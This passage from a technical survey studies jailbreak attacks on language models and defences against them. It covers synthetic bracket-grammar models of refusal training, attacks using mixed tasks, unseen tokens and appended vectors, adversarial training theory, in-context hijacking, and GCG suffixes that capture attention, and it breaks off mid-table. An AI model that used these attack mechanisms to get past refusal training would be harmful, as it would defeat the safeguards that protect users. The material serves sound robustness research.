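A miniature version can use brackets as text. Suppose the grammar generates either round text, such as `()()`, or square text, such as `[][]`, and there are three task tokens:

| Task token | Mapping | With round text | With square text |
|---|---|---|---|
| `M` | Reverses direction: `(` ↔ `)` and `[` ↔ `]` | Safe | Unsafe |
| `T` | Changes type: `(` ↔ `[` and `)` ↔ `]` | Safe | Unsafe |
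| `K` | Changes nothing | Safe | Safe |

The input `MT()()` is safe. `T` turns the text into `[][]` and `M` turns that into `][][`, which is the correct output. The input `MT[][]` is unsafe. Applying the mappings would give `)()(`, but after safety training the model should output `0000`, where the null token 0 stands for a refusal. A single token is enough to represent refusals because real chatbots refuse in similar words.

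The full-size grammar has six levels. Jain and colleagues divided the nonterminals at the third level into two groups, one whose text is mostly safe and one whose text is mostly unsafe. Safety training uses ten task tokens. Two are safe with any text, two are unsafe with any text, and the other six are safe with text from the first group and unsafe with text from the second. An input is safe if both of its task tokens are safe with its text, and unsafe if both are unsafe. The definition does not cover inputs with one safe and one unsafe task token.

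A model might learn to translate each text token separately and ignore the rest of the string. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues used four grammars in the first two stages and gave the same task token a different mapping in each, so the model had to infer the mapping from the surrounding text. Safety training used only one of the four grammars. The model had six layers and about three million parameters.

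### Three ways to train refusals

The safety data pair each input with a preferred output y⁺ and a less preferred output y⁻. For an unsafe input, y⁺ is a row of null tokens and y⁻ is the result of the mappings. For a safe input it is the other way round. With ℓ(y) for the negative log-probability of an output, the three training methods are:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** minimises ℓ(y⁺) and ignores y⁻.
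- **Unlearning** minimises ℓ(y⁺) − γℓ(y⁻), which also makes y⁻ less likely.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before safety training. If ℓ₀ is the copy's loss and σ is the sigmoid function, DPO maximises

$$\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\ell_0(y^+) - \ell(y^+)] - \gamma\,[\ell_0(y^-) - \ell(y^-)]\Big)$$

This expression grows as y⁺ becomes more likely than under the frozen copy and y⁻ becomes less likely. Jain and colleagues set β to 0.1 and γ to 0.01 or less, so making refusals more likely counted at least ten times as much as making compliance less likely.

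Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on outputs that refuse an unsafe input from the first token. Unlearning and DPO also lower the probability of each later token in a compliant output, given the compliant tokens before it, so only these two methods train the model on what to do once it has begun to comply.

### Four attacks

Each attack has a counterpart in the bracket world. `U` is a new task token with the same mapping as `T`:

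| Attack | Example | Output if the model complies | Modelled on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks | `MK[][]` | `][][` | Competing objectives |
| Mixed text | `MT()[]` | `][)(` | Competing objectives |
| Unseen task token | `MU[][]` | `)()(` | Mismatched generalisation |
| Appended vectors | `MT[][]` and up to ten vectors | `)()(` | Embedding-space attacks |

In the mixed-task example, `M` is unsafe with square text but `K` is safe. In the mixed-text example, both task tokens are safe with the round half of the text and unsafe with the square half. The model learned `U` before safety training, but the safety data omit it, much as a chatbot's safety data might omit a language the chatbot can read. Jain and colleagues reserved two of their 12 task tokens for this attack.

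The last attack optimises its vectors in ten gradient steps to make the model output the result of the mappings. Nobody could carry out this or any other embedding-space attack by typing.

The attack with an unseen task token closely matches mismatched generalisation. The two mixed attacks fit competing objectives less well, because safety training never included mixed inputs, so they are also cases of mismatched generalisation. The earlier training stages may even have included mixed text. In those stages, Jain and colleagues cut each text of 15 to 25 tokens from a string of 50 to 75, so a typical text probably contained material from more than one third-level nonterminal. The model had always followed instructions on such texts, and safety training taught it to refuse only when the whole text came from a single nonterminal.

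### How often the attacks worked

Jain and colleagues trained a model with each method at a medium and a small learning rate and tested it on 1,000 inputs of each kind. All six models output null tokens at least 99.6% of the time on ordinary unsafe inputs, so by that measure the safety training was almost perfect. The next table measures compliance, the share of output tokens that match the result of the mappings:

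| Method and learning rate | Safe | Unsafe, no attack | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unseen task token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning, medium | 99.8% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning, small | 99.7% | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| DPO, medium | 98.6% | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO, small | 98.7% | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Supervised, medium | 99.9% | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
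| Supervised, small | 99.7% | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

Jain and colleagues report no success rate for the appended vectors.

With DPO at the medium learning rate, the mixed-text attack succeeded 97.2% of the time and the mixed-task attack 31.5%. The second figure is less impressive given that the model complied with 11.8% of unsafe inputs without any attack.

With no attack, the supervised model with the medium learning rate output null tokens 99.8% of the time on unsafe inputs but also scored 51.6% for compliance. These figures cannot describe the same outputs, because a token cannot be both null and the result of the mappings. The compliance test probably supplies the correct earlier output tokens before the model predicts the next one. It would then measure whether the model *continues* to comply, which would also explain why supervised fine-tuning does worst. If so, the attack columns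 may overstate how often the model would begin to comply on its own.

Jain and colleagues conclude that DPO and unlearning make attacks harder than supervised fine-tuning does. The difference is large for mixed-task attacks but small for attacks using mixed text or unseen task tokens. With DPO and unlearning, raising the learning rate made mixed-task attacks much less successful but the other two slightly more successful.

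The mixed-text rate also depends on what counts as unsafe. The training rule does not determine the correct response to `MT()[]`. The model should refuse if one unsafe part makes the whole input unsafe, but comply if an input is unsafe only when all of it is. Jain and colleagues use the first definition when they count compliance as a successful attack, but the safety data did not specify it. Unseen task tokens avoid this problem because `U` and `T` have the same meaning, so `MU[][]` should be unsafe whenever `MT[][]` is.

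### What safety training changes inside the model

To find out how the model separates safe from unsafe inputs, Jain and colleagues averaged its activations, the numbers that a layer passes on, over many inputs of each kind. This gives a safe centre μ_S and an unsafe centre μ_U for every layer. The distance score of an input with activations a is

$$\tau = \lVert a - \mu_U \rVert - \lVert a - \mu_S \rVert$$

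An input's score is its distance from the unsafe centre minus its distance from the safe centre, so a positive score means the input is closer to the safe centre. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning separated them further than supervised fine-tuning did. Clustering the activations without labels also found the two clusters in the deeper layers.

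The next question is which weights produce the clusters. Let W be the first matrix of a feed-forward layer before safety training, and let ΔW be the change that safety training makes to it. The new matrix turns a vector a into

$$(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a$$

Jain and colleagues measured how much of ΔW's output in the last two layers lies in directions that W cannot produce. They used sin θ, where θ is the angle between an output direction of ΔW and the closest direction that W can produce. The value is 0 if W can also produce that direction and 1 if the direction is orthogonal to everything W can produce.

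The values were high after safety training, so ΔW was nearly orthogonal to W. But W maps 192 dimensions to 768, so its outputs span at most a quarter of the output space, and even a random direction would typically have a value of about √0.75 ≈ 0.87 or more. The better evidence is that the weight change was much less orthogonal to W in a control model, which Jain and colleagues trained further on ordinary instructions.

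They then measured how strongly ΔW responds to each kind of input. Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into terms, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s. For an input vector a, such a term contributes

$$s\,(v \cdot a)\,u$$

Each term adds s(v · a)u, so if s = 5, it adds 3u for an unsafe input with v · a = 0.6 and 0.1u for a safe input with v · a = 0.02. In the trained models, a few strong terms responded to unsafe inputs but hardly at all to safe ones.

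According to this account, safety training adds a small detector and leaves most of the original computation unchanged. An unsafe input triggers ΔW, which moves the activations in directions that the original matrix did not use, and the model outputs null tokens. The unsafe cluster also becomes long and thin. In one DPO model, a single direction accounted for about 62% of the unsafe cluster's variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster.

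Safety training also changed local sensitivity, which is the size of the gradient of the model's highest output score with respect to the input. Sensitivity fell for unsafe inputs, probably because they all have the same correct output, and rose for safe ones. It fell most in the DPO and unlearning models, but they still complied with over 92% of the mixed-text and unseen-token attacks. Jain and colleagues expected lower sensitivity to make attacks harder, but local sensitivity describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, and replacing a task token is a large change.

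### Whether similarity to safe inputs causes the failure

Jain and colleagues repeated these measurements on attacked inputs. The stronger the attack, the closer the activations were to those of safe inputs. ΔW responded to mixed text about as weakly as it did to safe inputs. Sensitivity also moved towards the values for safe inputs, though the two distributions did not fully overlap. They conclude that jailbreaks succeed because they produce activations too similar to those of safe inputs to trigger ΔW.

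The same measurements would also be expected if the similarity were a result of the attacks' success. Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks. In each of these, the model was about to output mapped tokens, as it does for a safe input, and the activations just before the output have to reflect that. If an attack let the early layers detect an unsafe input but blocked the refusal in the fifth of the six layers, the last layer's activations would still resemble those for a safe input. Comparing successful and failed attacks of the same kind, layer by layer, would show whether the similarity appears before the output is determined.

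The weak response of ΔW is better evidence than the distance score because it depends on the input to the changed matrix. But the measurements come from the last two layers, and safety training also changed the earlier layers, which may already have determined whether the model refuses.

Some of the similarity also comes from how the attacks are constructed. Mixed text is partly safe text, so its activations should lie closer to the safe centre whether or not the model complies. The appended vectors avoid this problem because the unsafe input stays the same, and the clusters moved steadily closer together as the number of vectors rose from one to ten. However, the attack optimised those vectors to produce the output that a safe input would get, and a search restricted to real tokens might not find a suffix with the same effect.

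### Adding more of the weight change

Jain and colleagues also intervened on the weights directly, by replacing W with

$$W + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

Setting α to 0 gives the model before safety training, and setting it to 1 gives the model after it. The clusters moved further apart as α increased, up to the highest value tested, 1.5. For supervised fine-tuning, values above 1 made the attacks less successful with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs, but DPO and unlearning did not show this benefit. Adding the ΔW from an unlearning model to a supervised one also made the supervised model more robust.

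The two models differ only in ΔW, so the weight change must cause the refusals, and moving α from 0 to 1 only confirms this. The results for α above 1 are more informative. If ΔW had no effect on the attacked inputs, multiplying it by 1.5 would change nothing. The improvement therefore suggests that ΔW still affects how the supervised model processes attacked inputs, but too weakly to cause a refusal.

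A more direct test would take a successful attack, add the missing ΔW response in one layer only, and check whether the model then refuses. Without this test, the mechanism is a well-supported description of how refusals work in this model, but only a plausible hypothesis about how attacks defeat them. In their conference slides, Jain and colleagues present the controlled setting as a way to generate plausible hypotheses.

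### Checks on Llama

For larger models, Jain and colleagues wrote about 50 short instructions by hand, each pairing an operator with an operand, and used GPT-4 to expand them into 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones. They tested Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on a subset of 100.

In the chat versions of both models, safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters, especially in deeper layers. They did not in the pretrained Llama-2, so the different words in the two sets cannot fully explain the separation. In Llama-2, the weight change was again largely orthogonal to the original weights, and it altered the activations of unsafe instructions more than those of safe ones.

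Meta did not release a Llama model with instruction training but no safety training. The weight change measured for Llama is therefore the difference between the pretrained and chat models, which includes the effects of instruction training. Those effects may partly explain the orthogonality. The Llama checks also compared only ordinary safe and unsafe instructions. They support the account of how safety training separates the two, but they do not test whether jailbreaks work by resembling safe inputs.

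### Later evidence from larger models

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, dispute the idea that safety has its own directions in a model's weights. In five Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters, they identified the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions.

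These directions made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective than random directions did. Removing them from a model trained on a mixture of the two reduced both its mathematical ability and its harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions reflect learning in general. The results were similar when they used DPO for the safety training.

This is evidence against calling ΔW a pure safety component in large models, but it doesn't contradict the measurements on the small one. Jain and colleagues asked which inputs trigger ΔW, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues asked what later training in the same directions can do. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and useful prompts produce activations in overlapping subspaces. Activations in overlapping subspaces can still form clusters that are far apart. For example, points near +1 and points near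 −1 on a line span the same one-dimensional space.

Other work examines whether jailbreaks produce activations similar to those of harmless prompts. *SoK* (2025), a survey of causal analyses, describes research in which successful jailbreaks moved a harmful prompt's activations towards an "acceptance direction" that leads to compliance. This agrees with Jain and colleagues. However, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that a simple classifier can reliably distinguish between jailbreaks and harmless prompts from the early layers onwards. The two sets of activations therefore differ in some respects, though the classifier may rely on differences, such as unusual wording, that don't affect whether the model refuses.

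Whether jailbreaks resemble harmless requests also depends on the layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared 150 prompts of each kind in Llama-2-7B-Chat. Successful jailbreaks resembled harmless requests at layer 5 but harmful ones by layer 15, which suggests that they do not work simply by looking safe. However, the comparison reduced each activation to two numbers and stopped about halfway through the model's 32 layers, so it did not cover the deepest layers, where Jain and colleagues found the clearest clusters.

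A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, which may reconcile these results. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found one direction in activation space for harmfulness and another for refusal. Shifting activations along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while shifting them along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and proposed that some jailbreaks suppress refusal whether or not the harm signal is present.

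The grammar model could hardly have revealed such a split. Nothing in its data distinguished safe from unsafe inputs before safety training, which then used the distinction only to teach the model when to output null tokens. A chatbot, by contrast, is trained on a great deal of text about harm before it is trained to refuse.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026) ran the most direct causal test so far in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They took pairs of prompts in which the model refused the original request but answered a jailbreak version of it. They copied activations from the refused prompt into the jailbreak, one token and one direction at a time. They chose each change by how much it was predicted to move the model's next-token probabilities towards those for the refused prompt, and recalculated the best next change after each one. In Llama-3.1-8B,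 an average of about six changes restored the refusal, while two earlier methods usually failed even after 20.

In one example, two changes in layer 11 restored the refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for computer code. That jailbreak apparently worked by making the request look safe. Copying *all* the activations should restore nearly any refusal, so the small number of changes needed is the informative result. Kumar and Ahuja judged refusal mainly by the first output token, which doesn't always predict whether the full reply is a refusal.

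They argue against a single explanation for all jailbreaks, since different attacks may strengthen or suppress different features. They also cite 2023 work by Zou and others in which the model correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

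## Training small transformers to resist corrupted and adversarial input

One response to a known weakness is to train on the inputs that expose it. The bracket classifier learned partly from strings that had fooled other models, and flip-flop models improved most when their training data included the rare strings. The simplest general version adds random errors to the training strings. A stronger version attacks the model throughout training and trains it on the strings the attack finds.

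### Completing damaged prefixes

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether their grammar-trained models could handle random errors. They took the first 50 symbols of a valid string, gave each a 15% chance of being replaced with a random one of the grammar's three symbols, and had the model write the rest. On average, a third of the replacements left the symbol unchanged, so five of the 50 changed. A completion counted as correct only if it formed a valid string with the original, uncorrupted prefix.

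They compared ordinary training with three ways of corrupting the training strings:

| Corruption in training | What changes | Accuracy on damaged prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | About 30% |
| Random symbols | Each symbol has a 15% chance of becoming a random one | 79% |
| Random nonterminals | Each nonterminal just above the symbols has a 10% chance of becoming a random one | 82% |
| Fixed nonterminal swaps | Each of the same nonterminals has a 5% chance of becoming the next one in a fixed order | 60% |

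Only the random-symbol corruption matches the damage in the test, but random nonterminals worked about as well. The three-point difference between them means little, since Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once. Accuracy was also about as high when 10% of the training strings were corrupted as when all of them were.

It is surprising that a model can learn to write correct strings from corrupted ones alone. The explanation lies in the sampling temperature τ, which changes the model's probability p(v) for each symbol v to

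$$p_\tau(v) \propto p(v)^{1/\tau}$$

Suppose a model is trained only on strings with random-symbol corruption, and the grammar allows just one symbol at each position. A model that fits this data accurately gives the allowed symbol a probability of 0.9 and each of the other two 0.05. At τ = 1, its chance of writing 200 symbols without an error is less than one in a billion. At τ = 0.1, its chance of an error at any one position is below one in a trillion. The high accuracies in the table come from similarly low temperatures.

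At τ = 1, the models mostly completed a correct prefix correctly but always made grammatical errors after a damaged one. With no prefix, they produced faulty strings about as often as the training data contained them. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a mode switch between writing correctly and writing with errors. Accurate prediction requires this switch because the researchers corrupted whole training strings, so an error early in a string made later errors more likely. A low temperature suppresses the errors without removing the faulty mode, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that keeping a model in the correct mode at high temperatures may take further fine-tuning. They inferred the switch from the models' outputs and did not locate it inside the network.

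Liu, Chen and Woodruff (2025), in *JEPA-Reasoner*, also used random errors but changed the architecture. They replaced up to 30% of the input symbols in strings from a similar grammar. Their model plans its whole output as a series of vectors before turning the vectors into symbols, so a wrong output symbol cannot affect the plan. They report that it resists noisy input better than an ordinary transformer.

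### Why random errors are a weak test

Tests with random corruption can miss rare failures that an attacker would find. There are about 68 million ways to change exactly five symbols in a 50-symbol string over a three-symbol alphabet, and Allen-Zhu and Li used only 2,000 samples for each accuracy figure in their additional robustness tests.

An attacker can also choose errors that add up, whereas random errors tend to cancel. Suppose a model's score is the sum of 100 numbers, and each can move up or down by 0.1. If the directions are random, the score typically moves by about 1, but an attacker who chooses every direction can move it by 10. Much of a transformer's computation consists of such sums.

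### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training replaces random errors with the worst ones an attack can find. If θ stands for the model's weights, A(x) for the permitted changes to a string x, L for the oracle's verdict and ℓ for the loss, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, L(x')\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current weights, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. Training alternates between the two, so the attack must be rerun whenever the weights change. Safety fine-tuning, by comparison, usually uses a fixed set of examples. The loss uses L(x′) rather than L(x) because an edit can change the correct label.

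In practice, the inner search is only approximate. A model may therefore learn to resist the attack used in training while other failures remain.

Researchers have worked out the theory of this problem for in-context learning rather than for grammars. An in-context learner is given solved examples and a new question in its prompt, and must infer the rule from the examples without any change to its weights. The theory mostly uses linear transformers, whose attention has no softmax. A short formula describes their predictions, so researchers can often calculate both the trained weights and the effect of an attack. No comparable formula is known for a softmax transformer trained on a grammar.

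### Hijacking a prediction with one example

Suppose each example consists of a list of numbers x and a label y, and the hidden rule is linear, such as y = 2x. After training on many such tasks, a one-layer linear transformer predicts the label of a new input x_q from N examples as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{c}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

where training fixes the constant c. (This form assumes that the numbers in x are independent and have the same variance.)

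If c = 1, the rule is y = 2x, and the four examples have x equal to 1, −1, 1 and −1, then each example contributes 2 for x_q = 1, and the prediction is correctly 2. An attacker who wants the answer 10 can change the first label from 2 to 34, because (34 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 10. Changing the first x from 1 to 17 has the same effect, and the formula doesn't limit the influence of an outlier.

Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, prove more generally that, at every stage of training, an attacker can make a one-layer linear transformer output any chosen number by replacing one example. They call this hijacking. Either the x or the label of the replacement can look normal, but the other may have to be extreme. With 40 examples instead of four, the false label above would have to be 322. Ordinary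 least squares, the standard method of fitting a line, has the same weakness.

They then used gradients to attack GPT-2-style transformers trained on prompts with 40 examples of 20 numbers each. Changing the numbers in one example was enough to bring the output very close to the target. Attacks that changed labels instead usually had to alter several examples. Longer prompts helped when the number of changed examples was fixed, but not when the proportion was fixed.

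Adversarial training helped considerably. Anwar and colleagues either attacked the model throughout 500,000 training steps or trained it normally for that long and then added 100,000 adversarial steps. The second method takes less compute and worked nearly as well. Models trained against three changed examples also became much more robust against seven. Training against false labels gave only a modest gain against changed numbers, and vice versa.

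The training attack took only five gradient steps per prompt, and the final tests also used gradient attacks, so a stronger search might find more failures.

Attacks transferred well between models with three or six layers, but poorly between larger models that differed only in their random starting weights. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the larger models learn different algorithms from the same data, but acknowledge that they might instead implement one algorithm in different ways.

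Poor transfer gives little protection, because it means only that the second model doesn't output the attacker's chosen number. Attacks calculated for the linear transformer failed to produce this number on the GPT-2 models but still caused large errors.

### Training on short suffixes

Every token in a suffix attack comes from a fixed vocabulary, so an attack that may use numbers of any size is a poor model of it. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the size of each change. The attacker adds M correctly labelled examples to the end of a prompt that already has N, and may then shift the x in each new example by a distance of up to ε.

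They ask how well a one-layer linear transformer trained against M_train altered examples withstands M_test of them. They could not solve the inner maximum exactly, so their model minimises a formula that is never smaller than the true worst-case loss. If x consists of d independent standard normal numbers, their result becomes

$$\text{worst-case error} \;\le\; 2d\left(\frac{g(M_{\text{test}})}{g(M_{\text{train}})^2} + 1\right), \qquad g(M) = 1 + \frac{d+1}{N+M} + \frac{\varepsilon^2 d M^2}{(N+M)^2}$$

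The error is half the squared difference between the prediction and the correct answer. The proof assumes a particular form of starting weights and training with infinitely small steps. To simplify the result further, Fu and colleagues assume that the suffix is at most proportional to the prompt in length and that ε is proportional to √d, about the typical length of x itself. The part of the bound that depends on suffix length is then at most proportional to

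$$N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffix only has to double to keep this term the same. This gives the paper's main claim, that training on suffixes of length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M.

The term may stay the same without being small, however. Here is the full bound for d = 20, N = 100, ε = √20 and an attack with 100 altered examples. The last column gives the average prediction on a clean prompt as a share of the correct answer, which is 1/g(M_train):

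| Altered examples in training | Bound on worst-case error | Clean prediction ÷ correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,802 | 83% |
| 5 | 951 | 47% |
| 10 | 240 | 22% |
| 20 | 67 | 8% |
| 100 | 40 | 1% |

Training on 20 altered examples brings most of the improvement, which supports the claim about short suffixes. But the model becomes robust by hardly responding to its input. A model that always answers 0 has an error of d/2 = 10 under any attack, while the bound is always at least 2d = 40. The theorem shows how the guarantee changes with suffix length, but not that the trained model makes useful predictions under attack.

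Fu and colleagues also tested the idea on five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Vicuna, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5. They trained each model to refuse harmful requests followed by GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and mixed in ordinary instructions to keep it useful. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens.

For GCG, the attack success rate (ASR) rose with √M_test/M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the ASR by at least 30% even for the longest test suffixes, and took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. The models lost some quality but did not collapse as the linear one does in the table above. A judge still rated their answers as about as good as those of an older OpenAI model, or better.

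The correlations are weak evidence for the square root itself. Any measure that rises with the attacker's suffix length and falls with the training length would probably correlate with the attack success rate too. For two other suffix attacks, the relationship was significant in only some models. Two more attacks almost never succeeded after training, which left little variation to explain.

Two attacks that do not use suffixes give a better idea of how far the protection extends. One of them, PAIR, asks another language model to write the jailbreak:

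| Attack and model | No adversarial training | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Vicuna | 84% | 53% | 42% | 55% |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5 | 71% | 20% | 25% | 26% |
| DeepInception, Vicuna | 76% | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepInception, Qwen2.5 | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lengthening the training suffixes eventually stopped helping against PAIR, which still jailbroke Vicuna about half the time. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly found that training against HotFlip or GCG did not reliably protect models that score texts, such as those that rank search results, against content inserted into the text.

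### Robustness on tasks not seen in training

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to train a model this way once and have it remain robust on new tasks. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) studies whether this is possible for in-context classification. The examples in the prompt are clean, and the attacker can change only the new input, by at most ε in each of its numbers.

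Each input has a few strong features, with an average size of α in the direction of the correct label, and many weak ones, with a smaller average of β. A one-layer linear transformer trained in the ordinary way gives every feature the same weight. After adversarial training, it weights each feature roughly by that feature's average in the prompt's examples, so strong features count for more.

Take ten strong features with α = 1, 90 weak ones with β = 0.1, and ε = 0.2. With every weight equal to 1, the average score for the correct label is 10 + 9 = 19, and the attacker can subtract 100 × 0.2 = 20, which reverses the answer. With the adversarial weights, the average score is 10 × 1² + 90 × 0.1² = 10.9, and the attacker can subtract only (10 + 9) × 0.2 = 3.8.

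Kumano and colleagues tested the same setting, along with pairs of classes from image collections. Each cell gives accuracy without and with an attack:

| Pretraining | Artificial task above | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% / 0% | 94% / 4% | 91% / 20% | 68% / 21% |
| Adversarial | 99% / 95% | 93% / 72% | 89% / 62% | 64% / 34% |

The model had not been trained on any of these tasks and received no adversarial examples for them. The trade-off was slightly lower accuracy on clean inputs, and the theory also predicts that the model needs more examples in the prompt.

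When the attack strength ε used in training exceeds a certain threshold, the best possible weights are all zero, and the model outputs 0 for every input. The threshold falls as the number of weak features grows. This limitation comes from the one-layer linear design, because answering with the sign of the largest feature would still work on the training tasks.

A theorem in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) removes much of this limit. It shows that a deep enough adversarially trained linear transformer can approach the lowest worst-case error any classifier could achieve, on every task in a family with normally distributed features. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Ordinary training cannot reach this optimum, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

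The proof compares the best weights without an attack, Σ⁻¹μ, with the best weights against an attack, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ. Here μ is the vector of the features' averages, Σ is their covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix, and τ ≥ 0 grows with the attacker's strength.

Suppose one feature has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has an average of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01. The ordinary weights are 1 and 30, so the classifier relies almost entirely on the second feature. An attacker who can move the input by a distance of 0.44 can easily cancel that feature. The best weights against this attacker, with τ = 0.5, are 0.67 and 0.59. The required number of layers depends on how many different variances the informative features have, so this example needs two layers.

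### Misleading examples that are true

An attacker may be able to mislead a transformer without using false examples. In *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-2 models for Rafael Nadal's best sport, and all answered "tennis". They then repeated the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" before the question. The 12-layer model switched to "basketball" after two repetitions, the 24-layer model after eight and the 36-layer model after 11. The deeper GPT-2 models are also wider, so depth may not be the only reason they resisted longer.

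To study depth separately, Li and colleagues analyse linear transformers that classify inputs by which side of a boundary they lie on. The attacker fills the prompt with copies of one example that closely resembles the new input but lies just across the boundary, so the example's correct label is the wrong answer for the new input.

In their analysis, the model starts from a rule memorised in training, and each layer adjusts this rule to the examples by one step of gradient descent. A deeper model takes more and smaller steps. With h misleading examples, n examples per training prompt, d features and L layers, the upper bound on the error has the form

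$$c_1 - c_2\left(1 - \frac{hd}{nL}\right)^{L}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. (The fraction is exact only up to constant and logarithmic factors.) More layers make the bracketed term larger and the bound lower, but the benefit soon levels off. If hd/n = 0.8, the term is 0.20 with one layer, 0.36 with two and 0.43 with eight, and it can never exceed 0.45. Reducing the number of misleading examples helps much more. In the experiments, deeper linear transformers resisted longer, but accuracy fell towards 50% as the misleading examples accumulated.

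Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth, but their attacker could insert examples of any size. Depth may help against true examples of normal size but not against extreme ones.

### The missing test on a grammar

None of these studies confines both attacker and defender to the strings of a grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li used a grammar but only random errors. The studies of in-context learning used deliberate attacks, but mostly on lists of numbers, which an attacker can change by any amount.

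Some of the mechanisms may not carry over to formal-language tasks. The model of Fu and colleagues becomes robust by responding less to its input, which helps when a small change should leave the answer almost the same. On parity, a less responsive model would make more errors, because flipping a single bit changes the answer.

He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, study in-context regression when the attacker can alter every example in the prompt. Their bounds indicate that learned position embeddings make a transformer generalise worse, particularly under attack. A designer could leave these embeddings out for regression, where the order of the examples doesn't matter, but a bracket recogniser needs information about order.

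One could test the suffix-length rule directly by training a Dyck-1 recogniser against balanced suffixes of four brackets and then attacking it with balanced suffixes of 16, the length the square-root rule suggests if the constant is 1. There are only 1,430 such suffixes, so one could try them all on each starting string and measure the worst-case accuracy exactly.

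## Comparing the synthetic results with attacks on large language models

*Logicbreaks* argues that a suffix can stop a transformer from following a rule by drawing attention away from it. Jain and colleagues conclude from their grammar experiments that an attack works by making an unsafe input resemble a safe one inside the model. Both papers include only limited tests of these ideas on Llama models. Other researchers have since run optimised attacks at scale on larger models and measured what happens inside them.

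### Suffixes that capture attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, optimising each on a single harmful request. They combined the suffixes with 741 requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts, and repeated key tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B with 100 suffixes each. A suffix's universality is the share of requests on which it works. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

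A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed template tokens, which mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked these tokens from attending to the attack's suffix. Nearly every attack then failed, while blocking the suffix's other routes to the reply stopped attacks only occasionally. They also copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request, which made the failed attack succeed in most of 300 pairs.

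To measure how far a suffix captures these tokens, they split the attention output at the last one into contributions from earlier tokens. If y is a layer's total attention output and y_T is the part that comes from a group of tokens T, the group's dominance score is

$$D_T = \frac{y_T \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. Suppose y = (2, 1), with the suffix contributing (1.8, 0.4) and the request (0.2, 0.6). The suffix then scores 0.8 and the request 0.2. Because the score depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, it can also reveal cancellation, which would push the suffix's score above 1 and the request's below 0.

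Successful GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreak instructions, and the request's own contribution nearly vanished. Across 350 suffixes, dominance at layer 20 had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality. The correlation persisted when the researchers used only prompts that the model refused, so high dominance is not just a by-product of compliance. The GPT-2 attention measurements in *Logicbreaks* could not rule out that explanation.

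Interventions support a causal role. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens by 90%:

| Model | ASR before | ASR after |
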